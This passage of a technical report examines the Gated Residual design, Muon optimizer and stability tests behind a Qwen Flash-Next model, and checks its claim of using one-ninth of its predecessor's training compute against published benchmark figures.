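2. Compute the read gates from all four branches: G = sigmoid(W_up · SiLU(W_down · R̂ / 4))
3. Blend the branches into the sublayer's input: x = (G₁ ⊙ R̂₁ + G₂ ⊙ R̂₂ + G₃ ⊙ R̂₃ + G₄ ⊙ R̂₄) / 4
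4. Compute one write strength per branch: s = 2 · sigmoid(W_write · R̂ / 4)
5. Add the sublayer's output y to every branch: Rᵢ,new = Rᵢ + sᵢ · y

Rᵢ is one branch, a list of 2,560 numbers called channels. R̂ is the four normalised branches joined end to end, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. RMSNorm rescales a list to a standard size, with a learned factor for each channel. SiLU is a smooth function. The W's are learned matrices.

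Suppose one channel has the normalised values 2, −1, 1 and 0 in the four branches, and its gates are 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The sublayer receives (1.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.55 in that channel. Each channel has its own four gates, so a sublayer can take one feature mainly from the first branch and another mainly from the third. Writing is less precise because each branch has a single scale for all channels. If s₁ is 1.5, the first branch receives the entire output multiplied by 1.5.

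All four branches start as copies of the token's vector. After the last layer, one more gated read merges them into the vector the model uses to score possible next tokens.

The read gate comes from GatedNorm, which Qwen had developed to steady training. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) introduced GatedNorm and reported that a single gate for the whole vector reduced extreme values about as well as a gate for each channel, but barely improved the model over the baseline. In GR, giving each channel its own gate also helped when reading, but had almost no benefit when writing, so Qwen kept one number per branch for the write.

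This precision takes many parameters. W_down reduces 10,240 numbers to 320, and W_up expands them back to 10,240. Together they have 6.6 million parameters in each sublayer, 160 times as many as a gate with one number per branch would need. Across all sublayers, these two matrices account for nearly all of GR's 0.6 billion parameters, which are about a tenth of those the model uses for each token. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the gates of six related designs and classes them all as lightweight except GR's read gate.

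GR has no mixing matrix. A branch changes only when a sublayer adds something to it.

### How much does it help?

Qwen compared four designs in models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 560 billion tokens. All but the first had four branches. The static version of mHC uses the same read and write weights for every token, while the dynamic version computes them from the token's current state.

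| Residual design | Loss | MMLU | MATH | MultiPL-E | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 1.617 | 64.29 | 53.92 | 37.15 | 50.91 |
| mHC, static | 1.596 | 64.62 | 55.08 | 40.94 | 52.49 |
| mHC, dynamic | 1.594 | 66.11 | 59.54 | 41.30 | 54.47 |
| GR | 1.590 | 66.69 | 61.18 | 42.00 | 54.66 |

GR scores higher than the ordinary residual on all nine benchmarks, with a large average gain of 3.75 points. The gain also seems to last at larger scale. In a model about eight times the size, GR lowered the loss by 0.026 after 276 billion tokens, almost the same as the 0.027 difference in the table.

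GR's 0.19-point lead over dynamic mHC is too small to mean much. GR scores higher on five benchmarks and lower on four, and nearly all of the lead comes from MATH. Qwen also calls the two comparable.

The drop in loss was a poor guide to the gain in benchmark scores. Moving from static to dynamic weights lowered loss by only 0.002 but raised the benchmark average by 1.98 points. The earlier step, from an ordinary residual stream to static mHC, lowered loss ten times as much but raised the average by 1.58 points.

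### Why could Qwen drop the mixing?

Qwen found that mixing the branches brought no significant improvement once the read and write gates were expressive enough. By contrast, in DeepSeek's earlier test of Hyper-Connections, mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learned read and write weights lowered it by only another 0.005.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. It reports average scores on five benchmarks for 15-billion-parameter models trained with different combinations of gates and mixing.

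| Mixing between branches | Fixed read and write weights | Learned read and write gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Constrained, as in mHC | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Unconstrained, as in Hyper-Connections | 56.0 | 56.2 |

(With fixed weights and no mixing, the network is the same as one with an ordinary residual.)

Unconstrained mixing or learned gates alone can provide most of the gain, and combining them adds little. The gain appeared to come from mixing in DeepSeek's tests because DeepSeek tried it first, with fixed weights, whereas Qwen tried it after adding the gates. The constraint that makes mixing safe also removes nearly all of its benefit, so there is little reason to include mixing in a model with good gates.

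Mixing may also still cause instability even with the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the normal learning rate, the gradient of the mHC model spiked to about 1.9 million, while the gradients of models without mixing stayed bounded. GR's gate also has a steadying effect, separate from the removal of mixing. Li and colleagues note that Tencent also left mixing out of its Hy4 preview.

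The memory-traffic argument for dropping the mixing is weaker than Qwen suggests. With four branches, the accelerator moves 10,240 numbers per token in and out of memory instead of 2,560. Qwen says that dropping the mixing saves one full read of the stream per sublayer. But the write step has to read all four branches anyway, and well-written software can mix them during that read. Zhang and colleagues count the same amount of data moved by such software with or without mixing.

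Dropping the mixing can still save training time, because the model no longer has to compute the mixing matrices. With a stream 1,024 channels wide, mHC added 26.8% to training time and a version without mixing added 10.1%. At 6,144 channels, both added about 7%. Flash-Next's width of 2,560 channels is between the two, so Qwen probably saved some training time.

The width of the stream adds more overhead than the mixing, especially in training. In *FlashNext-RL*, a study from the data company Snowflake, Yao and He (2026) calculate that keeping one copy of the stream for each layer takes about 129 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens, four times as much as an ordinary stream would take. The stream matters much less when the model writes for a single user, because one token's four branches take up only 20 KiB. The two matrices that compute the read gates are much larger, at 12.5 MiB in each sublayer,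 and the accelerator has to read them even for one token.

### Could a richer design do better?

Attention Residuals, a method from Moonshot, keeps the outputs of earlier sublayers separate instead of adding them to a few branches. Each sublayer scores these outputs and takes their weighted average as input, much as attention does with earlier tokens. A more efficient version first adds the outputs together in groups.

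Qwen compared both versions with GR in a 28-layer model. It also tested each design with GatedNorm added, which is the fairer comparison because GR already contains that gate.

| Residual design | Loss | Loss with GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 1.789 | 1.787 |
| Attention Residuals, groups of four | 1.773 | 1.768 |
| Attention Residuals, groups of two | 1.770 | 1.766 |
| Attention Residuals, every output separate | 1.762 | 1.758 |
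| GR | – | 1.762 |

The full version of Attention Residuals is 0.004 better than GR when it has the gate, and level with GR, as Qwen describes it, only when it doesn't. But every sublayer in the full version needs the outputs of all earlier ones, which *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) identifies as a serious memory and communication bottleneck. In a network as deep as Flash-Next, the last sublayer would have to draw on 96 vectors instead of four. GR gets most of the benefit at a small, fixed size, and it performs better than both of the grouped versions.

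Adding more branches doesn't seem to help much either. In a 430-million-parameter model without mixing, Li and colleagues found that going from four branches to eight lowered the loss by only 0.0028. They argue that both reading and writing are bottlenecks, because all the attention heads or experts in a sublayer receive the same blend and every branch gets a scaled copy of the same output. When they split each sublayer into eight groups, each with its own blend and write weights, the loss fell by 0.019 with four branches. Their gates can also be negative, unlike GR's, so a group can subtract one branch from another. The baseline in this experiment had one read gate per branch instead of one per channel, so the gain over GR might be smaller.

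### What do the four branches carry?

One branch carries results from the first layer deep into the network, while the other three mostly carry results between nearby layers. Qwen found this by comparing a 20-layer model with the Gated Residual to an otherwise identical model without it. Because nothing mixes the branches, each is a plain sum of past outputs, so Qwen could calculate exactly how much of each sublayer's input came from each earlier sublayer.

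The clearest example is how much the Gated DeltaNet sublayer in the first layer contributes to the input of the attention sublayer in the 16th. Thirty sublayers come before that attention sublayer, so an equal split would give each about 3%. The DeltaNet sublayer's share was 2.0% in the ordinary model and 13.8% with GR. With GR, its share stayed above 7% for every sublayer that read it from the 11th layer to the 20th, so it did not fade with depth.

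This works because the model writes heavily to the long-range branch in the first layer and very little after that, while later layers keep adding to the other branches. In each of five GR models that Qwen checked, exactly one branch was long-range. The typical distance between writing and reading was 10.9 layers for that branch and 3.4 to 3.9 layers for the others. All four branches start out identical, so chance determines which one becomes the long-range branch.

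A layer can also send one output along two branches at different strengths, which isn't possible in a single stream because every output fades at the same rate. The first layer's expert sublayer supplied 19.2% of the input to a sublayer two layers later, up from 13.9% without GR, and 5.8% of the input to the 16th layer's attention, up from 0.8%.

GR strengthened paths between adjacent layers and paths that span more than twelve layers, and weakened those in between. The average path did not get much longer. The sublayers that drew most on the long-range branch were mainly attention sublayers. Qwen suggests that attention brings back information that the Gated DeltaNet layers have compressed away. The measurements are consistent with this, but they show only how much of an input comes from each source, not how much the model's answers depend on it. Switching off the long-range branch would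 be a better test.

### Can the model move less data?

Qwen tried two ways to make the four branches cheaper at inference, and only one worked. In trained models, two of the four branches usually received most of each sublayer's output. Qwen therefore tried limiting each sublayer to the two branches with the highest gate values, both from the start of training and from partway through. (The technical report describes this as limiting reads in one place and writes in others.)

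The shortcut made little difference to loss or benchmark scores in pre-training, but the model was clearly worse after post-training. Using different limits in different layers did not fix this. Qwen abandoned the idea, but doesn't say how large the drop was or what caused it. Removing position encoding had failed in the same way.

The method that worked was to store the branches in the eight-bit FP8 format. Eight-bit numbers lose precision if a few are much larger than the rest. In Flash-Next, the gates limit how much each sublayer can add to the stream, so the values stay within a narrow range. Qwen reports almost no loss of quality but gives no scores. FP8 halves the stream from 20 KiB to 10 KiB per token, which is still twice the size of an ordinary sixteen-bit stream.

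## How was the model trained, and what kept training stable?

Qwen trained nearly all of the main model with the Muon optimizer, using larger batches and a higher learning rate than its Qwen3.5 recipe would have called for. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the full run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Qwen's tests suggest that both Muon and the gates in the residual stream helped keep training stable.

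### How does Muon update a matrix?

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, and the software computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. AdamW, the usual optimizer, bases each parameter's adjustment on that parameter's past gradients, while Muon computes the adjustments for a whole matrix together.

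Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The strength of a pattern is its singular value. A few strong patterns can dominate a gradient, so an ordinary training step changes little else. Muon gives all the patterns in its update roughly equal strength.

PyTorch's *Muon*, a page in the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, sets out the procedure. With Qwen's settings, it works like this:

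1. Add the new gradient to a running total: M = 0.95 · M_old + g
2. Look slightly ahead: N = g + 0.95 · M
3. Divide N by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1
4. Orthogonalize the result with eight Newton–Schulz iterations, which gives X
5. Rescale and apply: W_new = W − η · 0.2 · √max(A, B) · X

Here g is the gradient, W is the weight matrix, A and B are its dimensions, and η is the learning rate. The running total, called the momentum, smooths out the noise of single batches. A gradient from 14 steps ago still counts about half as much as a new one.

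The fourth step pushes every singular value towards 1 without changing the patterns. Computing the singular values directly would take too long, so Muon uses only matrix multiplications, which accelerators do quickly. The simplest version, described in *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025), replaces each singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³ at every iteration.

| Singular value at the start | After 1 iteration | After 3 | After 5 | After 8 |
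|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.328 | 0.659 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.076 | 0.252 |

Weak patterns take a long time to catch up. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, used a steeper formula that multiplies very small values by about 3.4 at each iteration, but the values never settle at 1 and are left with an error of around 0.3. Qwen adopted Polar Express, which changes the formula at each iteration, first to raise small values quickly and then to bring all values close to 1. Amsel and colleagues, who developed Polar Express, used it to train a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and reached a loss of 3.340, compared with 3.398 using Jordan's formula.

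Five iterations are usual, according to *Turbo-Muon* (2025). Qwen uses eight, which take 60% more arithmetic, because they made sudden jumps in the gradient smaller and rarer in its stress tests, though it gives no figures. Outside evidence on whether extra iterations help is mixed. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) identifies the failure to amplify very weak patterns as the method's main limitation. But *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) compared five iterations with exact orthogonalization on a small artificial task, much gentler than Qwen's stress tests, and found that the error left after five iterations made no material difference.

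The last step corrects for the matrix's shape. After orthogonalization, the typical entry of an A × B matrix is about 1/√max(A, B), so large matrices would get smaller changes per parameter. Multiplying by 0.2 · √max(A, B) brings the typical entry to 0.2 for every shape. This is close to the size of AdamW's steps and, according to PyTorch, lets developers reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW.

Muon was no longer a risky choice by 2026. Moonshot had used it for Kimi K2 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5, and *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) mentions that Microsoft used it for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

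### Which parameters does Muon train?

Muon suits matrices that turn one vector into another. Qwen kept a version of Adam for the rest.

| Part of the model | Optimizer | Qwen's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, most attention and Gated DeltaNet projections, n-gram key and value projections | Muon | they act as linear maps |
| Routers | AdamW | Muon made them unstable early in training |
| Matrices that compute the Gated Residual's read gates | AdamW | better results, perhaps because they are so long and narrow |
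| Output gates in attention and Gated DeltaNet | AdamW | as good as Muon or slightly better |
| Decay and write strength in Gated DeltaNet | AdamW | one number per head, so nothing to orthogonalize |
| Token vectors and output scores | AdamW | orthogonalization is impractical or unhelpful |
| N-gram table | Adam without weight decay | none given |

The experts hold most of the main model's parameters, so the exceptions are small apart from the n-gram table.

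Qwen's explanation is that each router output is the score of a single expert, and these scores are largely independent, so they have no shared structure for Muon to exploit. Using Muon on the routers later in training did no harm but brought no significant gain.

Qwen turned off weight decay for the n-gram table. Weight decay pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Qwen may have turned it off because it would keep shrinking the rows for rare phrases between their few appearances in the training text.

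Qwen also had to split some matrices before using Muon. Megatron-LM, the training software, stores the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer as one large matrix for speed. It does the same with the two input matrices of each expert and with the inputs of Gated DeltaNet.

Orthogonalizing such a stack lets a large gradient in one matrix shrink the updates to unrelated matrices. Suppose the gradients of a query matrix and a key matrix each contain one pattern, both driven by the same combination of inputs, and the query's pattern is ten times as strong. If Muon handles the gradients separately, both patterns end up with a strength of 1. If it handles the stack, it treats the two patterns as one, and the query's part gets 0.995 while the key's part gets 0.0995, so the key matrix changes only about a tenth as much. The stack also has the wrong shape for the rescaling step.

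Splitting attention and Gated DeltaNet inputs into separate heads improved both loss and benchmark scores. For the experts, splitting hardly changed the loss but raised the scores slightly. The Qwen team doesn't say how large these gains were.

Muon needs each matrix whole, but large training runs split matrices across many accelerators. Qwen handled this with its own system, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Canzona*. The system assigns each matrix to one accelerator and balances the load by estimated computation, because matrices with equal numbers of parameters can need very different amounts. In tests with older Qwen3 models on 256 GPUs, each training step ran 1.57 times as fast as with NVIDIA's method.

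### How did Qwen choose the learning rate and batch size?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size is the number of tokens used to compute each step. A bad choice of either wastes computation, but testing many settings on the full model would take too much computation. Developers therefore find the best values for small models, fit a formula to them and extrapolate to the full model.

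Qwen had such a formula for Qwen3.5. The best values depend on the architecture and the optimizer, and both had changed, so Qwen fitted a new formula. It gives much larger batches and higher learning rates, and lowers the learning rate more slowly as models grow. Qwen hasn't published the formula, but it ran two checks on the predictions.

Alibaba checked the batch size on a small model trained for a long time, where an overly large batch should do the most harm. The model had 10.8 billion parameters, 0.89 billion of them active, and trained on 4 trillion tokens.

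| Tokens per batch | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 12.6 million (old recipe) | 1.5774 |
| 25.2 million (predicted best) | 1.5702 |
| 37.7 million | 1.5707 |

Doubling the batch size lowered the loss by 0.0072, and increasing it further gave no additional improvement. Qwen also matched the learning rate to each batch size, so the gain isn't due to batch size alone.

The learning rate check used a short training run of a large model, where instability is the main danger. The model had 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active, and trained on 419 billion tokens.

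| Setting | Tokens per batch | Learning rate | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2 million | 0.00068 | 56.41 |
| Predicted best | 8.4 million | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
| Lower learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Higher learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Larger batch | 10.5 million | 0.00201 | 60.06 |

The old recipe scored lowest on all seven benchmarks, and its loss was 0.0078 higher than with the predicted settings. The four new settings had almost the same loss, but their average benchmark scores differed by up to 1.4 points. Qwen evaluated each run once, so a difference of that size may be noise. The 4.1-point gap to the old recipe is much less likely to be noise.

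This is a large gain for two changed settings, and it shows how much Qwen would have lost by keeping the ones that suited an earlier design. It isn't evidence that the new architecture is better than the old one, because all five runs used the same model.

### Why did Qwen stop ramping up the batch size?

Large training runs often start with small batches and increase them over time. Early in training, a small batch usually gives a good enough estimate of how to update the weights, so a large one wastes tokens. Small batches with a matching learning rate also tend to make the first steps easier to stabilize.

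Qwen had reason to doubt that this still helped. In its experiments, a batch that was too small did more damage than one that was too large. *MuonAll* (2025) cites a similar finding by the company Essential AI, that models trained with Muon still learn efficiently from each token at very large batch sizes. Large batches also suit a model with many experts, because with ten of 512 experts chosen per token, the average expert processes only about 2% of the batch.

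Qwen trained the 10.8-billion-parameter model again in two runs, raising the batch size in steps from 6.3 million tokens to 25.2 million over the first 524 billion tokens. One run kept the same peak learning rate as the run with a constant batch size, and the other lowered it. Their final losses were 0.00025 and 0.00035 higher than the constant-batch run's, which is within the normal variation between runs.

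Ramping up the batch size took 18.8% more optimizer steps, or about 30,000 on top of 159,000. The number of tokens was the same, so total computation didn't rise nearly as much, but training took longer and was no more stable. Qwen therefore started the real run at the full batch size.

The ramped runs sometimes pulled ahead just after reaching the full batch size, because they had taken more steps by then. They lost this lead as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

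### How did Qwen test stability?

Some failures appear only in very large or very long runs, where restarting is expensive. Qwen tried to provoke them in a smaller model by setting the learning rate too high and never lowering it. The smaller model had 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

Qwen counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded the median of the surrounding 201 steps by more than 0.1. It also counted how often the gradient was clipped, meaning scaled down because its size exceeded 0.5.

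| | Old structure, AdamW | Old structure, Muon | Muon and Gated Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per 10,000 steps at twice the best learning rate | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spikes per 10,000 steps at four times the best learning rate | 183 | not reported | 0 |
| Clipped steps at four times the best learning rate | 213 of 19,932 | 0 | 0 |

At twice the best learning rate, the whole improvement comes from Muon, and adding the Gated Residual does not change the number of spikes. At four times the best rate, Muon alone prevents clipping. The version with the Gated Residual has no spikes at that rate, but there is no spike count for Muon alone, so how many spikes the Gated Residual removed is unknown.

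The AdamW run engaged the clipper on about 1% of steps, so Qwen's description of it as "engaging the clipper continuously" is an exaggeration. The 183 spikes are the more serious problem.

### What does the gate do on its own?

To separate the gate's effect from Muon's, Qwen trained the same 28-layer model twice with AdamW at three times the best learning rate. The runs differed only in whether they used GatedNorm, the gate inside the Gated Residual. The gate cut spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps and clipped steps from 256 to 20.

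So the gate can make training about ten times steadier without Muon. The test doesn't measure how much the gate adds when Muon is also used, and it doesn't cover the four branches.

Qwen's preferred explanation comes from its earlier paper, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. Language models tend to develop a few channels with enormous values, which the network seems to use to control the scale of the others. Normalization rescales all the channels together, so one huge value makes every other value smaller. If 2,559 channels have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, normalization shrinks the smaller ones to about 0.45. The network then learns to suppress the huge channel itself.

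Capping the large values makes training less stable. In a model with 2 billion parameters, values normally peaked at around 6,000. When the researchers capped them at 100, training broke down early. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but with frequent spikes and a slightly higher loss. A gate instead lets the network turn its signals down directly. When the researchers added GatedNorm to a model that already had gates in its attention layers, the peak fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved.

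The stress tests are consistent with this explanation. Without the gate, the extreme values grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while spikes increased much faster. With the gate, the extreme values at three times the best learning rate were smaller than those in the ungated model at the normal rate.

Extreme values can't fully explain the spikes, though. At twice the best learning rate, the Muon runs had larger extreme values than the AdamW run but far fewer spikes. Muon must stabilize training in some other way, perhaps because orthogonalization limits how far any single pattern can move in one step.

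### Did the real run show the same gains?

The Qwen team compared the first 276 billion tokens of the real training run with two other runs that used the same data order, optimizer and learning rates.

| | Qwen3.5 structure with Muon | With Gated Residual added | Full Flash-Next design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with the first run | – | 0.026 lower | 0.058 lower |
| Median gradient size | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
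| Gradient size exceeded on 0.1% of steps | 0.298 | 0.071 | 0.066 |

A loss 0.058 lower means the model gave the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. Only the run without the Gated Residual reached the clipping threshold. Qwen then completed the full run without capping extreme values inside the attention layers or the experts, two further safeguards that some developers use.

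The stability result is convincing because it comes from the real model at its normal learning rate. The loss figures are less convincing. The second part of the improvement, 0.032, comes from a refined Gated Residual and the n-gram table together, and it may be worth less than it appears because loss overstated the benefit of larger tables in Qwen's smaller models. The sparse attention contributed nothing to these results, since Qwen added it much later.

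All three runs also shared one set of learning rates, which may have suited the new design better than the old one. *Tune the Baseline First* tested a proposed improvement to Muon's weight decay. About 90% of the improvement disappeared in the smallest models once the researchers tuned the standard method equally carefully. That figure doesn't carry over to Flash-Next, because those models were tiny and a larger share of the improvement survived in bigger ones. But Qwen didn't report a separately tuned run of the old structure. Also, 276 billion tokens is only the beginning of training, and the batch-size experiment showed that an early lead may not last.

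### What has Qwen not disclosed?

Qwen describes its optimizer in more detail than its data. The technical report doesn't specify what text Qwen trained the model on, how Qwen filtered it or how much of it other models wrote. It gives the total number of tokens only as roughly a third of the predecessor's, but Qwen gave a total of 15 trillion for Qwen3-Next. The report also omits the type and number of accelerators, the length of the run, the final batch size, the peak learning rate and how Qwen trained the vision encoder.

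The model card, which Unsloth reproduces, lists post-training as a stage but gives no details. By contrast, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) explains how the team built large numbers of coding tasks with automatic checks and let the model learn from the results.

Without a description of the training data, outsiders can't check whether it contained benchmark questions. Two shortcuts, removing position encoding and using fewer residual branches, failed only in post-training. Because Qwen hasn't described its post-training, other developers can't tell whether these shortcuts are bad ideas in general or just didn't work with Qwen's methods.

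## Did it cost one-ninth as much to train as its predecessor?

Pre-training Flash-Next took about one-ninth of the computation used for Qwen3.7-Plus, but nobody outside Alibaba knows whether it cost one-ninth as much. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports "roughly 1/9 the training FLOPs" (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs). Qwen has published neither the run's dollar cost nor the number of accelerator-hours it used.

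### Where does the ratio come from?

Developers usually estimate training arithmetic with a simple rule:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, the model multiplies each activated parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Computing the gradient takes about four more.

Flash-Next activates 6 billion parameters, compared with 17 billion in its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Plus, and was trained on about a third as many tokens. Qwen doesn't disclose either token total, but the ratio is enough for this comparison.

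| | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Activated parameters | 6 billion | 17 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | about 3 trillion |
| Training FLOPs | 3.6 × 10²² | about 3.1 × 10²³ |

This makes the ratio about 1/8.5. Rounding 6/17 to a third gives Qwen's one-ninth. The token figure is also approximate. At 30% the ratio would be 1/9.4, and at 36% it would be 1/7.9. "Roughly a ninth" describes this range fairly.

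Activating fewer parameters cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 2.8, and training on fewer tokens cuts it by a factor of 3. The shorter training therefore accounts for about half of the reduction on a log scale.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic attention layers do to compare tokens. Based on the dimensions in the model card, this adds about 5% to Flash-Next's arithmetic on sequences of 4,096 tokens. On sequences of 262,144 tokens, full attention would add more than three times the rule's total. Qwen used sparse attention for the last 200 billion tokens, which avoids most of that extra arithmetic. But it doesn't report how much of either model's training used long sequences, so the true ratio could differ somewhat from the estimate.

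The optimizer, Muon, matters much less. By Qwen's formula, orthogonalizing the updates to all the experts takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per step, which is less than 1% of the arithmetic for a batch of 8.4 million tokens.

The one-ninth ratio applies only to the comparison with Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen also compares Flash-Next with Qwen3.8-27B, but outsiders can't calculate how much computation that model's training took without a token count. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, the 27B model would have needed 4.5 times as much computation as Flash-Next.

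### How did this become a cut in cost?

The word "cost" seems to have come from Alibaba. Qwen writes "a ninth of the training cost" at one point in the technical report, although it uses FLOPs in the abstract and conclusion.

Chinese coverage on launch night went further. Yangtse Evening Post's *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026) reported that Qwen had trained the model with one-ninth of the resources. It put the fall in training cost at "nearly 90%" in one paragraph and 90% in another. iFeng attributed the "nearly 90%" to Alibaba. Much of its article matches the Yangtse text word for word, so both probably worked from the same company statement.

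English-language outlets repeated the claim. Pandaily put "One-Ninth Training Cost" in its headline, and OODA Loop's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs* attributed the claim to Alibaba. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gave no ratio and reported only Alibaba's statement that the new architecture significantly reduces training and inference costs.

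A ratio of 1/8.5 is a reduction of 88%, so "nearly 90%" is reasonable. But that is a reduction in the amount of arithmetic, and the cost in money need not have fallen by the same proportion.

### Is the smaller model as good?

The saving would mean little if Flash-Next were much worse than its predecessor. Qwen compared the base models, before post-training, on 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus | Difference | Qwen3.8-27B |
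|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 | 87.51 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 | 87.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 | 68.60 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate knowledge) | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 | 44.86 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 | 89.56 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 | 45.01 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 | 93.18 |
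| MATH (competition mathematics) | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 | 60.54 |
| EvalPlus (Python) | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 | 76.05 |
| MultiPL-E (eight programming languages) | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 | 74.50 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain (software fixes) | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 | 41.66 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 | 86.37 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 | 79.74 |
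| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 | 74.37 |
| Average | 76.8 | 76.2 | +0.6 | 72.1 |

Flash-Next leads Qwen3.7-Plus on eight benchmarks and trails on six, by at most 2.6 points. Four of the 14 differences are smaller than 0.4 points, so the eight-to-six count means little. The two models are about equally good on these tests, as Qwen intended.

Alibaba was more selective in its launch text. It cited SuperGPQA, GSM8K and SWEBench-Pretrain as examples of benchmarks where the new base model beat one three times its size. Flash-Next leads by only 0.34 points on GSM8K, and it trails the larger model on MATH, the harder mathematics test, and on MultiPL-E, a programming test.

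SWEBench-Pretrain adapts SWE-bench. In the original, a model has to fix a real problem in a software project, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Base models are poor at working through such a task on their own, so Qwen gave each one a description of the problem and the relevant code files, asked for a patch (a list of lines to change), and measured how closely the patch's text resembled the correct one.

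A score of 50.99 therefore doesn't mean Flash-Next solved 51% of the problems. A working fix written in an unusual way would score poorly, while a patch that changed the right line to the wrong value could score well. The measure can help compare base models, but it is weak evidence of how many bugs they can fix.

Scores can also depend heavily on the test setup. In its separate comparison of sparse and full attention, Qwen reports 72.3 on EvalPlus for Flash-Next with sparse attention, 6.5 points below the score in the table above. That gap is bigger than any between Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen doesn't explain it, but it may have used a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or different prompts. The three models in the table were presumably tested the same way, so their scores should be comparable.

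TNW objected that all of Alibaba's numbers are self-reported. The objection applies to the training ratio as well as the scores, since outsiders can check Qwen's division but not the token counts used in it.

### Why were fewer tokens enough?

Training Flash-Next on fewer tokens was not unusual, because developers often train smaller models on less text. It has about a third of its predecessor's activated parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens, so the number of tokens per activated parameter hardly changed. This doesn't explain how Flash-Next reached the same scores with fewer activated parameters and less training.

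The new architecture is the best-supported explanation. It had a lower loss in Qwen's early comparison on identical data, which Qwen says helped the model match Qwen3.7-Plus. But Qwen doesn't estimate how many tokens this saved.

The n-gram table may also have helped, since it adds 51 billion parameters that the rule for training FLOPs doesn't count. SemiAnalysis points out that the number of activated parameters is therefore an incomplete guide to cost.

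Better training settings probably contributed too. In Qwen's learning-rate experiment, the Qwen3.5 recipe scored well below the new settings. If Qwen trained Qwen3.7-Plus with the old recipe, a 397-billion-parameter model with better settings might have reached the same scores with fewer tokens, which would make the ratio less impressive.

Qwen answers this objection by saying that architecture, efficiency and optimization form "one coupled system". The new architecture made training more stable, which allowed a higher learning rate. That is a good reason to judge the recipe as a whole, but it means the one-ninth figure doesn't measure the benefit of the architecture alone.

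Better data could also explain part of the result. Removing duplicates and low-quality pages, or adding more worked solutions, can help a model learn more from each token. Qwen doesn't describe the data for either model, so outsiders can't tell how much it changed between them.

Qwen3.8-27B provides weak evidence that data alone doesn't explain Flash-Next's results. It belongs to the same generation but uses the older architecture, and it scores lower than Flash-Next on all 14 benchmarks. The evidence is weak because Qwen doesn't say whether the two models used similar data, and the 27B model also stores far fewer parameters.

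Qwen may also have used distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger model. Qwen mentions it only for the sparse-attention indexer. The technical report neither mentions nor rules out a larger teacher such as Qwen3.8-Max. If Qwen did use one, the ratio would exclude the cost of training the teacher and generating its outputs.

To separate these causes, Qwen would have to train the old architecture to completion with the new data and settings. That run would cost about as much as training Flash-Next itself, and Qwen stopped well short of it.

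### What does the ratio leave out?

The ratio leaves out post-training, which can take a lot of computation because the model has to write many long attempts at each task. It also leaves out the experiments Qwen used to choose the design. The technical report gives enough detail to estimate, with the same rule, how much computation some of those experiments took.

| Experiment | Runs | Activated parameters | Tokens per run | Equivalent amount of Flash-Next training |
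|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, including gradual increases | 5 | 0.89 billion | 4 trillion | 3.0 trillion tokens |
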